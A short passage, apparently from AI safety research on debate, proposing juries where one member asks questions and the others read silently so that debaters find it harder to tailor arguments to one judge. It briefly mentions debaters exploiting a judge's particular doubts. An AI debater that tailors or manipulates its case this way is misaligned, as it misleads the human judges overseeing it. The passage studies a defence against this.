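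A jury might also make tailoring harder if one member asked questions while the others read in silence. The debaters would learn one person's doubts but would need to persuade the rest too. However, the silent members would have no way to reveal their own misunderstandings. This is still a proposal, and it could be tested by comparing such juries with ones in which every member can ask questions.
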